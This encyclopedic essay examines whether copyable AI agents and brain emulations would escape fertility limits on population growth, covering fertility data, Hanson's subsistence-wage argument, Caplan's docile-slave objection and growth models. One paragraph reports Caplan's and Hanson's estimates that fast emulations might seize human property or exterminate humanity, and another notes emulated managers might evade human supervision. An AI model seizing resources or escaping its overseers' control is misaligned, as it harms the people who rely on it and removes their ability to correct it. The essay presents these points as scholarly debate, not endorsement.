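# Copyable AI agents, digital minds and human fertility as a limit on population growth

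## The argument from falling birth rates, and what copying changes

In most of the world, births per woman have fallen for decades. Some writers on the far future infer that advanced civilizations stop growing and stay on their home planets. That inference applies to beings that reproduce as humans do, but anyone with a working program and a spare computer can run a second copy of the program. If AI systems or simulated human brains come to do the work that people do now, the number of workers could depend more on the price of hardware than on how many children people want. Economists and philosophers disagree about where that would lead, partly over old questions about wages and growth and partly over what such minds would want.

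### Fertility and replacement

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Replacement fertility, the rate that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration, is about 2.1 where mortality is low. The extra 0.1 is needed because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before the end of their childbearing years.

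The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) estimates that the world fertility rate was 2.2 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990 and around 5 in the 1960s. The rate was below 2.1 in 131 of the 237 countries and areas in the UN's data (55 per cent). According to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, a short note drawn from the same data, 68 per cent of the world's people live in these places, which include India, China, the United States and Brazil. The rate was below 1.0 in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine.

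It is less certain that the world as a whole has fallen below replacement. The UN expects the global fertility rate to reach 2.1 only in 2050, but the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that humanity is probably below replacement already. The estimates differ partly because the two economists set replacement for the world nearer 2.20, since more children die in poor countries, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The rest of the difference comes from births, which in recent data for 37 countries were about 1.65 million (9.3 per cent) lower than the UN had projected. The UN's projections date from 2024, and the UN Population Division still presented that edition as its flagship report in autumn 2026.

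World fertility fell from 2.35 births per woman in 2019 to 2.20 in 2023, according to the World Bank series that the St. Louis Federal Reserve republishes as FRED's *Fertility Rate, Total for the World*. It may therefore have crossed the higher threshold as early as 2023. Fernández-Villaverde thought so at the time, and Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren’t Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024) gives his 2023 estimate as between 2.1 and 2.2. The claim for 2026 is plausible on these numbers, but it depends on a few hundredths of a birth per woman, and birth counts in many poor countries are probably not that exact.

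The population of a country with many young women keeps growing for decades after they start having fewer children each. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* attributes 79 per cent of the world's expected growth to 2054 to this youthful age structure. Its central projection is for the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. According to Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population*, 64 countries and territories were past their peak in 2026.

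Below replacement the decline compounds. If *F* is the total fertility rate and *R* the replacement rate, each generation is *F*/*R* times the size of the one before, and after *k* generations the population is

N<sub>k</sub> = N<sub>0</sub> × (F/R)<sup>k</sup>

With *F* at 1.5 and *R* at 2.1, each generation is about 0.71 times the size of the last. The population halves in two generations, and after ten, or roughly three centuries, between 3 and 4 per cent of it is left. The result is very sensitive to *F*. After ten generations, about 21 per cent is left if *F* is 1.8, the UN's projection for 2100, but 0.06 per cent if *F* is 1.0.

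### The argument from affluence

Writers who extend this arithmetic to other civilizations usually have the Fermi paradox in mind: the galaxy is old enough for one expanding civilization to have filled it, yet astronomers see no sign of any. Popular versions of the argument appear in Big Think's *How the pursuit of pleasure could doom all intelligent life* and in Compact's *Only Religion Can Deliver a Star Trek Future*. In the latter, every technological civilization collapses demographically once it can limit its own reproduction. A longer treatment comes from Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, who expects any intelligent species to have few offspring once it has no predators, keeps its infants alive, controls conception and lives well. Stated as premises, the reasoning is roughly this:

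1. Affluence brings fertility below replacement and keeps it there.
2. Advanced civilizations are affluent.
3. So the populations of advanced civilizations stop growing and then shrink.
4. Civilizations expand because growing numbers need more room and resources.
5. So advanced civilizations lose the pressure to expand, and stay at home.

The evidence for premise 1 is good but does not quite match its wording. World Bank figures cited by Dougan show 1.4 births per woman in high-income countries, 1.5 in upper-middle-income countries, 2.6 in lower-middle-income countries and 4.7 in the poorest. Spending to reverse the trend has done little so far. Singapore committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, after its rate fell to 0.87 in 2025. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries since 1950 and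 found that the recent fall in fertility has been steepest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They think the very rich nations may end up with the highest fertility in a shrinking world, though still below replacement. A safer premise would be that fertility falls below replacement under modern conditions, in both rich and middle-income countries, and that nothing in an economy pushes it back up. The rest of the argument works equally well with that premise.

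Dougan's own forecast is that fertility will settle at 1.35 and the human population will drop to 10,000 around the year 3000. This assumes that one rate holds for centuries, and nobody has grounds for confidence in a rate that far ahead. He also writes that global fertility has fallen by 15 per cent a year since 2016, but the World Bank series he uses fell by less than 7 per cent in total from 2019 to 2023.

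Premise 4 was already in doubt two decades ago. In *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, the physicist Gros observed that falling birth rates had led many people to question whether humans have an innate drive to multiply, and that they now saw intellectual and emotional challenge, more than crowding, as the reason to settle space. A civilization with a shrinking population could still expand for such reasons.

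In Gros's model, advanced civilizations switch between expanding and stagnating. Let *g* be the rate at which expanding civilizations found new colonies, *e* the rate at which they die out and *c* the rate at which they lose interest in expanding. In the simplest case, where they never regain interest, the number of expanding civilizations stays bounded as long as *e* + *c* is greater than *g*. A quiet galaxy then requires only that civilizations lose interest often enough, not that every rich society stops growing. But *g* depends on how quickly a colony can find enough workers to build the next one. If workers no longer have to be born and raised, *g* could be much higher, and the same rate of losing interest might no longer be enough to keep the number of expanding civilizations bounded.

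That possibility also affects step 3 of the argument. Low fertility shrinks a civilization's population only if new minds come solely from parents who want children. Most statements of the argument leave this premise out, presumably because it has held for every mind so far.

Dougan asks why machines do not colonize the galaxy after their makers die out. He answers that they probably never become conscious, remain tools, and stop operating when the last human dies. His evidence is that nobody has seen machines colonizing the galaxy. This is close to circular, since depopulation was supposed to explain why we see no colonization, and the same observation fits equally well with technological civilizations being extremely rare. The answer also conflates consciousness with self-replication, though a machine could build more machines without being conscious, and a conscious machine could have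 no interest in doing so. Dougan also predicts, without giving evidence, that humanity will reject cloning and other artificial ways of making people on ethical grounds. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are more guarded about the human trend, writing that "all of this could change with AI or shifts in population composition."

### Agents, emulations and digital minds

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. At the end of 2026, agents are ordinary commercial products, and companies run them singly or in large teams. Each agent runs on a model, a large file of numbers (the weights) set by training. A computer that loads and runs this file is running a copy, or instance, of the model. Many instances can run at once, on different tasks and for different customers.

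An emulation, also called an upload or em, is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one. Making one would require a map of the brain's neurons and their connections, a good account of what each neuron does with the signals it receives, and enough compute (computation per unit of time) to run the emulation.

Work on animals has gone furthest with the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation in which every neuron is the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. When they stimulated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube became active. Experiments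 on live flies confirmed most of the model's predictions of this kind. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected the model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed, though separately built controllers worked out the leg movements. The brain model simulates a fly's wiring, but it doesn't learn or hold any individual fly's memories, and it falls well short of an emulation in the sense above.

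A wiring diagram of a whole mammal brain is much further off. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion connections. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Reproducing what a brain does also takes more than a wiring diagram. Biologists have had one for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, and have struggled ever since to reproduce the worm's behaviour from it.

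A digital mind is an AI system or emulation with traits, such as stable goals and agency, that make it a candidate for moral consideration. An emulation of a person would be an obvious candidate. Whether AI agents qualify is an open question, because philosophers disagree about which traits count and whether any present system has them, and there is no accepted test. An agent may do a worker's job, such as booking flights, without being a digital mind.

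### What it takes to make one more

| | A child | A copy of an emulation | Another instance of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Nine months, then about two decades | Time to transfer a file and start it, once hardware is ready | Usually seconds to minutes, once hardware is ready |
| Cost | In the United States, over $230,000 to age 17 | Hardware, energy and upkeep; price unknown | A share of a server, often at a few dollars an hour or less |
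| Training | Starts afresh with every child | None beyond the original's | None beyond the original's |
| Whose consent | The parents' | Whoever controls the file, and perhaps the emulated person | Whoever holds the weights and pays for the hardware |

The figure for a child is the US Department of Agriculture's estimate for a middle-income family with a child born in 2015. It leaves out the cost of university and what the parents could otherwise have earned or done with their time.

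Training accounts for most of the difference in cost between copying a mind and raising a child. Suppose that the first copy of a mind costs *T* to train or scan and that each copy needs hardware and energy worth *h*. Then *n* copies cost *T*/*n* + *h* apiece. If *T* is a billion dollars, making a million copies reduces each one's share of it to a thousand dollars. Parents and schools can't spread their costs this way, because nobody can transfer one child's education to the next. Each copy also starts with everything the original had learned, which for an emulation would mean a whole adult life.

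Consent is more relevant to the missing premise. In a free society, a birth needs at least one person who wants or accepts a child and will bear much of the cost of raising it. A company starts another instance of a model because it expects the work to be worth more than the computing bill, and it does so without seeking the model's consent. If the developer has published the weights, others can run the model without the developer's consent too. Emulations fall between the two cases. A person would presumably have to agree to the original scan, but after that the emulation itself, an employer or a thief might control the file, depending on law and computer security. Human wishes still matter to copying, but the relevant wish is to get work done, and people who want few children may want a lot of work done.

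### Three meanings of population

In ordinary demography, one head count serves several purposes because almost everyone who works can also be well or badly off, own things and vote. With copyable minds, "population" can mean the number of workers, the number of beings whose welfare counts morally, or the number who hold property and political power, and these counts can differ.

Suppose a country has 10 million people, 5 million of whom work, and a fertility rate of 1.5. Its companies start running 20 million AI agents, each of which does the work of one person and has no experiences or legal rights. A generation later, ignoring migration and the delay caused by age structure, the country has about 7 million people, 3.5 million of whom work. Counting the agents, the workforce has grown from 5 million to 23.5 million, but the number of beings whose welfare counts has fallen from 10 million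 to 7 million, and ownership and votes are divided among those 7 million.

If the 20 million agents can suffer, the country has 27 million beings whose welfare counts but still only 7 million people with any political say. If they are emulations with full civil rights, all three numbers have gone up, and the original citizens are a minority of voters.

The argument from affluence is strongest for humans as owners and decision-makers, since fewer births mean fewer of them unless they live much longer or let other kinds of mind join them in those roles. It hardly applies to workers once companies can copy them. Yet a civilization needs workers to build power stations or spacecraft, and it may also need them for research, if economists are right to tie long-run growth to the number of minds looking for new ideas. A shrinking population of citizens could in principle direct a growing workforce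 for as long as it liked, or decide that it had enough workers.

There are three competing views of the outcome. In the Malthusian view, which the economist Robin Hanson has worked out in most detail for emulations, copies multiply until wages fall to machine subsistence, the income that just pays for a copy's hardware, energy and upkeep. In the second view, computing power replaces population as a source of economic growth, so output and research keep increasing while the number of people stays flat or falls. In the third, copies multiply only as far as people want what they produce and permit them to run, so human demand, ownership and law limit their number.

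## The case that copying leads back to subsistence wages

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Economists mostly accept this as a description of the world before the Industrial Revolution. Since then output has grown faster than population and wages have risen, partly because the number of workers can only grow slowly. A factory can double its stock of machines in a few years, but raising and training a new lawyer takes about 25 years and depends on parents wanting a child.

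*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) argued that brain emulations would remove the limit that human fertility places on population growth. After nine years in AI research, Hanson thought that designing a mind from scratch might be harder than copying one. A programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how the program works. Hanson thought engineers might do the same with a brain once they understood its smallest parts.

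### The contract lawyer

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and does not care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would have to find work. But the copy would be an adult who remembered law school and years of practice, so she could start earning as soon as a client hired her. The original agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living. Hanson says this depends on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any money she starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

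A copy of a lawyer can start life in debt. If lawyers earn well above subsistence, a lender can pay for her hardware, and she can repay the loan from her wages and still be glad to exist. To discourage default, lenders could refuse to deal with any copy whose relatives had defaulted.

Hanson then considers the original's feelings about her copies, which he had set aside. She might enjoy their company, and would probably dislike competing with them for clients. These feelings raise or lower the lowest income at which she would make another copy, but such an income still exists, and it acts as her reservation wage. Unless somebody stops her, she makes copies until lawyers' pay falls to that level.

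Pay would fall almost as far even if most emulated lawyers refused to make copies for low wages. An ordinary lawyer who will work for very little has almost no effect on pay, because she can fill only one job. But suppose that 999 out of 1,000 emulated lawyers will not make copies for less than $100,000 a year, and that the last will do it for $15,000. Once pay falls below $100,000, the 999 stop copying, but the last lawyer's copies can fill every job that clients offer for less. Pay ends up at the lowest wage that any capable mind will accept, however high the average minimum is. Many lawyers lose their places even though the profession has grown, and a large share of those at work are copies of one person. Hanson's argument does require a few such minds, because a single willing lawyer, or a handful who could conspire, might hold back copies to keep pay up.

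He expects this to take time. People learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, so a profession can absorb only so many newcomers at once. Copies of one mind also tend to think alike, which hurts them in work that requires originality but may help them build a reputation in contract law. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. If no emulation knew a trade, copies would start learning it once the pay covered their minimum and the cost of learning. Most of these obstacles would delay the fall in pay but not change the level it finally reaches.

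### When copying stops

The argument implies a simple rule. Let *w*(*N*) be a lawyer's yearly pay when there are *N* lawyers, including copies. Let *r* be the yearly rental cost of one copy's hardware, *e* the cost of energy and upkeep, and *m* the least the copy will live on beyond that. Then it pays to make another copy as long as

w(N) > r + e + m

Hanson describes two limits on how far copying can lower wages. Copying reaches a values limit when almost no capable mind thinks another life is worth starting at the current wage. It reaches a subsistence limit when minds cannot cover their expenses on less, because any further cut in their living standard would reduce their output, and so their pay, by even more. He expects the values limit to stop holding wages up eventually, because minds that accept low pay will be the ones that multiply.

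Some invented numbers illustrate the rule. Suppose there are one million lawyers earning $150,000 each, and pay falls as their number grows:

w(N) = $150,000 × (N / 1 million)<sup>−0.5</sup>

A copy of the lawyer costs $15,000 a year. Her hardware sells for $30,000 and rents for $9,000 a year ($6,000 for wear and $3,000 for interest). Energy and upkeep cost $4,000, and she will not live on less than another $2,000. The first copy earns $150,000 a year and spends only $6,000 of it on energy, upkeep and living, so she can pay off her hardware in under three months. Lenders would presumably compete to finance the next copy. Copying stops at 100 million lawyers, when pay has fallen tenfold to $15,000, the cost of a copy. By then the total wage bill has risen from $150 billion to $1.5 trillion.

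The exponent, 0.5 here, measures how quickly pay falls as the number of lawyers grows. The table shows the same calculation with exponents of 1 and 2.

| Exponent | Extra lawyers wanted if pay halves | Lawyers when copying stops | Final pay | Total wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | – | 1 million | $150,000 | $150 billion |
| 0.5 | 300% | 100 million | $15,000 | $1.5 trillion |
| 1 | 100% | 10 million | $15,000 | $150 billion |
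| 2 | 41% | About 3.2 million | $15,000 | About $47 billion |

Pay falls to $15,000 in every case because the final level depends only on the cost of a copy. The exponent determines how many lawyers there are by then. If *w*<sub>0</sub> is the original pay, *c* the yearly cost of a copy and *a* the exponent, the number of lawyers grows by a factor of (*w*<sub>0</sub>/*c*)<sup>1/*a*</sup>. A population explosion therefore requires both cheap copying and customers who want far more of the work when its price falls. Without that extra demand, the profession can grow only threefold while its total earnings shrink by two-thirds.

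The result also depends on competition. Hanson pointed out that a family of copies might centralize its decisions about copying, much as a software company sells its product for more than the cost of one more copy. If one family controlled the whole profession in the first example, it would do best to stop at 25 million lawyers and keep pay at $30,000, earning a yearly surplus of $375 billion. With an exponent of 1 or more, extra lawyers would add nothing to total earnings, so the family would have no reason to expand the profession. In a passage of his later book that his colleague Bryan Caplan reproduced on Econlib, Hanson explicitly assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing.

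If hardware is scarce, copies can live at subsistence even when wages are well above that level. Suppose there are only enough computers for three million copies to work alongside the original million lawyers, so pay stops falling at $75,000. The copies are no better off, because they bid against each other for computers until the rent reaches $69,000 a year and they again have $2,000 each to live on. The owners of the computers collect the difference, and the human lawyers, who need no hardware, keep half their former pay.

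### Growth and wages in the whole economy

The lawyer example holds the demand for legal work fixed. If copies enter every trade, they also build machines, buy things and raise output, which could push wages back up. In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, examined this with a standard growth model, to which he added machines that can do a person's job:

Y = A L<sup>α</sup> K<sup>β</sup> M<sup>γ</sup>, where L = H + U

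In one model, output depends on technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, including education. Labour is the sum of human and machine workers. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and human wages rise in step with output per head. Once computers are cheap enough, investors invest in machine workers until these earn the same return as ordinary computers. From then on, the wages of both humans and machines follow the price of computers.

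With steady growth, the model gives a growth rate of

g = (a + α′h + γ′p) / (1 − β − γ′)

where *a* is the growth rate of technology, *h* that of the human population and *p* the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology improving by 1 per cent a year, the human population growing by 1.5 per cent and computer prices halving every two years. Before machine workers, α′ and γ′ are simply α and γ, and the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year, doubling every 16 years. Afterwards labour's weight of 0.25 moves from the slow-growing human population to fast-improving computers, so that α′ is 0 and γ′ is 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

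In Hanson's model, wages halve every two years, as computer prices do, and the number of workers doubles about every ten months. Income per human could still rise quickly if humans kept a constant share of the capital. Human wages could rise too if rich people were willing to pay for services that only a human can provide. If such jobs kept a weight of 0.05 in production, the economy would double every 27 months.

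The forecast of rapid growth depends almost entirely on falling hardware prices. If computer prices stayed level after machine workers arrived, the formula would give growth of 4.3 per cent, as in Hanson's baseline, and wages would stop falling. The model also assumes that factories can build machine workers instantly and that these never wear out. Its other assumptions are more cautious, since doubling every input less than doubles output and technology progresses at its old pace. When Hanson let technology improve with production experience, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model no longer had a steady growth rate. Because the results are so sensitive, the direction of change is more credible than any particular number.

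A more realistic version of the model has many kinds of job, and computers first take over those where humans have the smallest advantage. Each computer makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time before they fall. The change could then be quick, and in one example computers go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. Hanson also mentioned that extrapolating from earlier jumps in growth gave a median date of around 2025, with wide uncertainty, for the start of an era in which the economy doubled every year or two. That date has passed without such a jump.

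*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) extends the argument into a book-length forecast. Once firms have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an emulation's hardware and utilities. Wages could therefore stay somewhat above the floor, at up to $52,000 in the lawyer example. In his forecast, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. Extra pay for talent mostly disappears, because a brilliant worker is as easy to copy as a mediocre one, and employers who now economize on lawyers would hire more of them and fewer janitors.

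Emulations in the book work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. Short-lived copies do most of the work; each is made at the start of a working day and ended or retired by its close. Emulations are poor in the sense that they earn little above their costs, but they need not be hungry, ill or in pain, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Retirement is cheap because retired emulations can run slowly, and the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. In the lawyer example, running a copy at a thousandth of human speed would cost about $13 a year in hardware and energy.

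The book assumes that this economy doubles every month. Caplan, reviewing it on Econlib, called this its "single craziest claim". Hanson gave two reasons for it. First, a 3D printer could already make about half of its own parts in three days, so a complete self-copying machine might need one to five weeks, depending on how long the other half took. Second, growth had jumped by large factors twice before, with farming and with industry. Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources, and that humans would have to fill in, at human speed, wherever emulations did a crucial task badly. He would be amazed if growth even doubled. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps.

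Two earlier jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third, and the part the printer could not make was presumably the harder half. But the argument about wages does not depend on monthly doubling. If computers were built slowly, pay would fall later and the owners of existing machines would get richer, as in the example with only three million copies, but copies would still earn just enough to live on.

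### Machine subsistence and human subsistence

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, consider the wage argument as part of a larger discussion of what digital minds could claim from everyone else. Digital minds can be copied quickly because factories can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for its manufacture. Their population could therefore change as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations do over centuries. If copying continues until the wage equals the cost of one more mind, with natural resources as the limit, wages approach machine subsistence.

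The subsistence wage for a digital mind could be far below what a human needs to stay alive. A digital mind does not need food or a warm house, and the price of computing has fallen enormously. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. If wages fell to that level, humans could not live on them, and neither could older digital minds that needed more hardware to do the same work.

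The older minds also face deletion. Suppose one mind earns $16,000 a year on hardware that costs $15,000, and a newer edition can earn $20,000 on the same machine. The owner gains $4,000 a year by replacing the first with the second, which is ready for work at once. An employer gains nothing from the death of a dismissed human worker, and the next generation of human workers takes decades to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom think that applying ordinary software practice to digital minds could produce enormous numbers of short-lived minds, psychologically adult but perhaps only hours old.

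Whether this is terrible depends partly on whether a copy is a separate person. In 1994 Hanson suggested that some minds would regard the end of a recent copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Shulman and Bostrom allow that an exact copy might count as another instance of the same person. But if each copy is a separate being, and dying young is a serious loss to someone who could have lived for centuries, then each has a strong claim to the resources it needs to keep running.

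Such claims would be very hard to satisfy. To help, a government might pay every mind an income *t* on top of its wages. Copying would then continue while *w*(*N*) + *t* is greater than *r* + *e* + *m*. In the lawyer example, a payment of $5,000 would let copying continue until wages had fallen to $10,000. There would be 225 million lawyers instead of 100 million, the programme would cost over $1.1 trillion a year, and each copy would still have $15,000. A payment of $15,000 or more would cover the whole cost of a copy, so copying would continue for as long as the money lasted.

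Malthus similarly complained that poor relief in England encouraged population growth. This objection is weak in a country where fertility stays below 2.1 children per woman however generous the benefits are, so an income guaranteed only to humans would not cause runaway population growth there. An income guaranteed to all minds would require some control over who could create new minds.

### Virtual wealth and docile workers

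Caplan's earliest objection, on Econlib in 2009, was that economic value need not depend on the supply of atoms. If people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, he saw no reason for growth ever to stop in simulations, where everyone could rule a private utopia. The economist Tyler Cowen commented under the post that this helped Hanson's case, since virtual people would be among the easiest things to produce. Another reader pointed out that computers that could make an existing mind's surroundings more splendid could also run another mind, so a finite supply of computing leads to the same trade-off between population and living standards as a finite supply of farmland. Caplan's point does make subsistence look less grim, because once someone has designed a virtual palace, millions can share the design at little extra cost.

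His objection of 2016 concerns the kind of mind that buyers would choose. Caplan (2016) argued in five steps that most emulations would in effect be slaves with little human personality:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, and neither would the law.
2. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, so self-interest would decide how to treat them.
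3. Apart from morals and law, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know how much each worker can do, especially if owners can select for docility.
4. Copying removes that reason. An owner can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve and then demand the same from all the others.
5. Humans would have little cause to give up control later, since kindness would cost more as the number of emulations grew, and workers selected for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

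Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he regards this as a splendid outcome for humanity.

Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery*, drawing on research on slavery. Even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority. He put their share at about 10 per cent in both the Roman Empire and the American South. That is far too low for the South, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. Owners gained most from threatening pain when the work was simple and physical, such as picking cotton. In jobs that needed judgement or initiative, they tended to give slaves more freedom and a share of the earnings. Most emulations would do complex work, and Hanson thought that an ordinary debt for hardware would give investors nearly everything that ownership could. He also argued in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy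 the original brain, so the first people scanned would be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless someone killed people to scan them.

He told Gizmodo that slavery "offers little profit when wages are near subsistence". The lawyer example supports this in the end state, where an owner who pays only for a copy's hardware and energy saves $2,000 a year, less the cost of supervision. If every owner did the same, competition would pass the saving on to clients, pay would settle at $13,000 and the profession would grow from 100 million to about 133 million. But on the first day, when lawyers still earn $150,000, the owner of an unpaid copy makes $137,000 a year. The motive to treat emulations as property is therefore strongest at the beginning, when legislators would be deciding whether to allow it.

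The history of slavery is also a weaker guide than Hanson suggests. Slave owners were limited to the people they captured, bought or bred, but a buyer of emulations could test thousands of minds and copy the most compliant. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill the whole market for slaves. His case then depends on whether docile workers are good at complex jobs. He found that psychologists associate docility with neuroticism, which tends to lower productivity, as well as with agreeableness, which can raise it. But these are average tendencies, and a buyer needs only one docile mind that is also good at the job. Caplan, however, gives little support for his claim that such workers would have hardly any personality, and people who do difficult work well usually have opinions about it.

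Supervision is another difficulty for Caplan. Peter McCluskey, commenting on his post, pointed out that emulations might run so fast that three or four years would pass for them between a human owner's daily checks. The owner would need other emulations as managers, and those managers might prefer to work for themselves.

Wages fall in both Hanson's and Caplan's accounts. If Caplan is right that buyers would choose docile minds, pay falls slightly further than Hanson expects, because a docile mind accepts less than an assertive one. The accounts differ in the moral character of the result and in who decides whether another life is worth starting. Hanson's lawyer decides this for herself, while in Caplan's account her owner decides.

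### Poor copies and rich owners

Even if each copy earned little, others could become very rich. After a conversation with Hanson in 2011, Caplan summed up their agreement on Econlib as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon was an economist who argued that growing populations make people richer. Machines would live on their wages, while biological humans would live well because they owned land, companies and the machines.

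In the lawyer example, $1.3 trillion of the final $1.5 trillion wage bill goes to hardware and energy, and the copies keep $200 billion to live on. Clients also gain, because they get a hundred times as much legal work for ten times the money. Hanson argued in 1994 that most people could gain if they held a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations. He preferred a tax on copies, with the proceeds going to those who lost out, to a ban on copying.

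Humans as a group could grow very rich while most of them became poor, because people own very different amounts of capital. If a human lawyer's pay falls from $150,000 to $15,000 a year, replacing the lost $135,000 takes $1.35 million in savings at the 10 per cent interest rate in the example. A lawyer with no savings has only the $15,000. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* made this point by rewriting the slogan as plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, which it said was Karl Marx's forecast.

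Human owners would also have to hold on to their property. Caplan calculated that if each generation of fast-running emulations had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing it, the chance over one calendar year would be about 40 per cent, because so many generations would pass in that time. After a debate in October 2016, he reported on Econlib that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant "at most" 30 per cent. Neither figure comes from a model of how such a seizure would happen, but both men evidently thought human ownership was at risk.

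### Which conclusions need emulations

AI agents have arrived before emulations, contrary to the order Hanson expected in 1994. This does little to weaken the argument about wages. In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) distinguished the effects of any factory-made machine that can replace a worker from those specific to emulations. With any such machine, the number of workers can grow as fast as factories allow, and human wages have to fall to the cost of the competing machines. People who own shares or land can still do well.

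Most of the social detail depends on emulations: workers who remember being human, fall in love and gossip, clans of copies who know each other's minds, and an elite workforce descended from a few hundred volunteers. The contract lawyer's decision in its original form also requires an emulation, since she has a reservation wage and can sign for a loan. Present AI agents have no reservation wage and cannot sign for loans. The company that runs an agent pays for its hardware and energy, so *m* is zero in the stopping rule, and copying continues until one more instance would not earn enough to cover its computing costs. Caplan argued on Econlib that emulations and other AI would differ only modestly in practice, because buyers would choose robot-like humans to copy. That is about right for wages but much less so for welfare, since low pay might make a hundred million emulated lawyers poor but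 would not do so to an agent without experiences.

Recent economics papers treat AI as labour that can be copied, without mentioning brains. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as synthetic labour that firms can replicate almost instantly and at fairly low marginal cost. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect economic growth, treats adding computing power to a task as adding "digital workers" to it.

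Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, applies the Malthusian argument to any AI that can do every human job. The argument depends on inputs such as land and energy being scarce. If investment could expand every input in step with the workforce, wages would not have to fall. If some essential input is fixed, each additional worker eventually adds less to output than the one before. Better technology can outweigh this for years, and Barnett thinks wages may well rise at first because AI will speed up invention. But he expects invention to slow as it approaches physical limits, after which more AI workers would push wages down towards the cost of the energy that runs them. He guesses that there is about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within a century.

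Some economists reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least bad relative to machines. Barnett accepts this but notes that it guarantees only that humans will have work. Their wages could still be too low to buy food, particularly if AI companies were bidding for farmland.

Other economists are less sure that wages would fall. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would greatly raise growth and reduce labour's share of output, but that wages could rise or fall depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change. The two positions are closer than they look, because a machine that can do a worker's whole job caps that worker's pay at the cost of running the machine, except where customers insist on a human. If a machine lawyer costs $15,000 a year, human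 lawyers competing with it can earn no more than that, but if it needs $200,000 worth of scarce computing time, they can go on earning $150,000.

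## The case that growth needs computing power and not people

Falling birth rates worry growth economists because fewer people probably means fewer new ideas. In their models, long-run gains in living standards depend on how many people are looking for ideas, so a shrinking population eventually stops getting richer. If computers can do the research, growth depends on computing power instead, and an economy could keep growing while its population fell.

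### Why a shrinking population runs short of ideas

Any number of people can use an idea at once. A second hospital needs its own X-ray machine, but nobody has to discover X-rays again. A larger population makes more discoveries, and everyone benefits from each of them. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones and others developed in the 1990s, adds that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Its central equation is

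dA/dt = d L A<sup>1−b</sup>

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, measured by how much a worker can produce with them, and *L* is the number of people looking for new ones. The constant *d* is the productivity of each searcher, and the positive constant *b* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of ideas, *d L*/*A*<sup>b</sup>. If *b* is 3, an economy that has doubled *A* needs eight times as many searchers to keep *A* growing at the same rate.

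Growth therefore holds steady only if *L* rises as fast as *A*<sup>b</sup>, which grows *b* times as fast as *A*. If the population grows at rate *n*, long-run growth is

g = n/b

With *b* at 3 and population growth of 1 per cent a year, living standards rise by a third of 1 per cent a year. A country can exceed this rate for a while by moving a larger share of its people into research, but that share cannot rise above 100 per cent.

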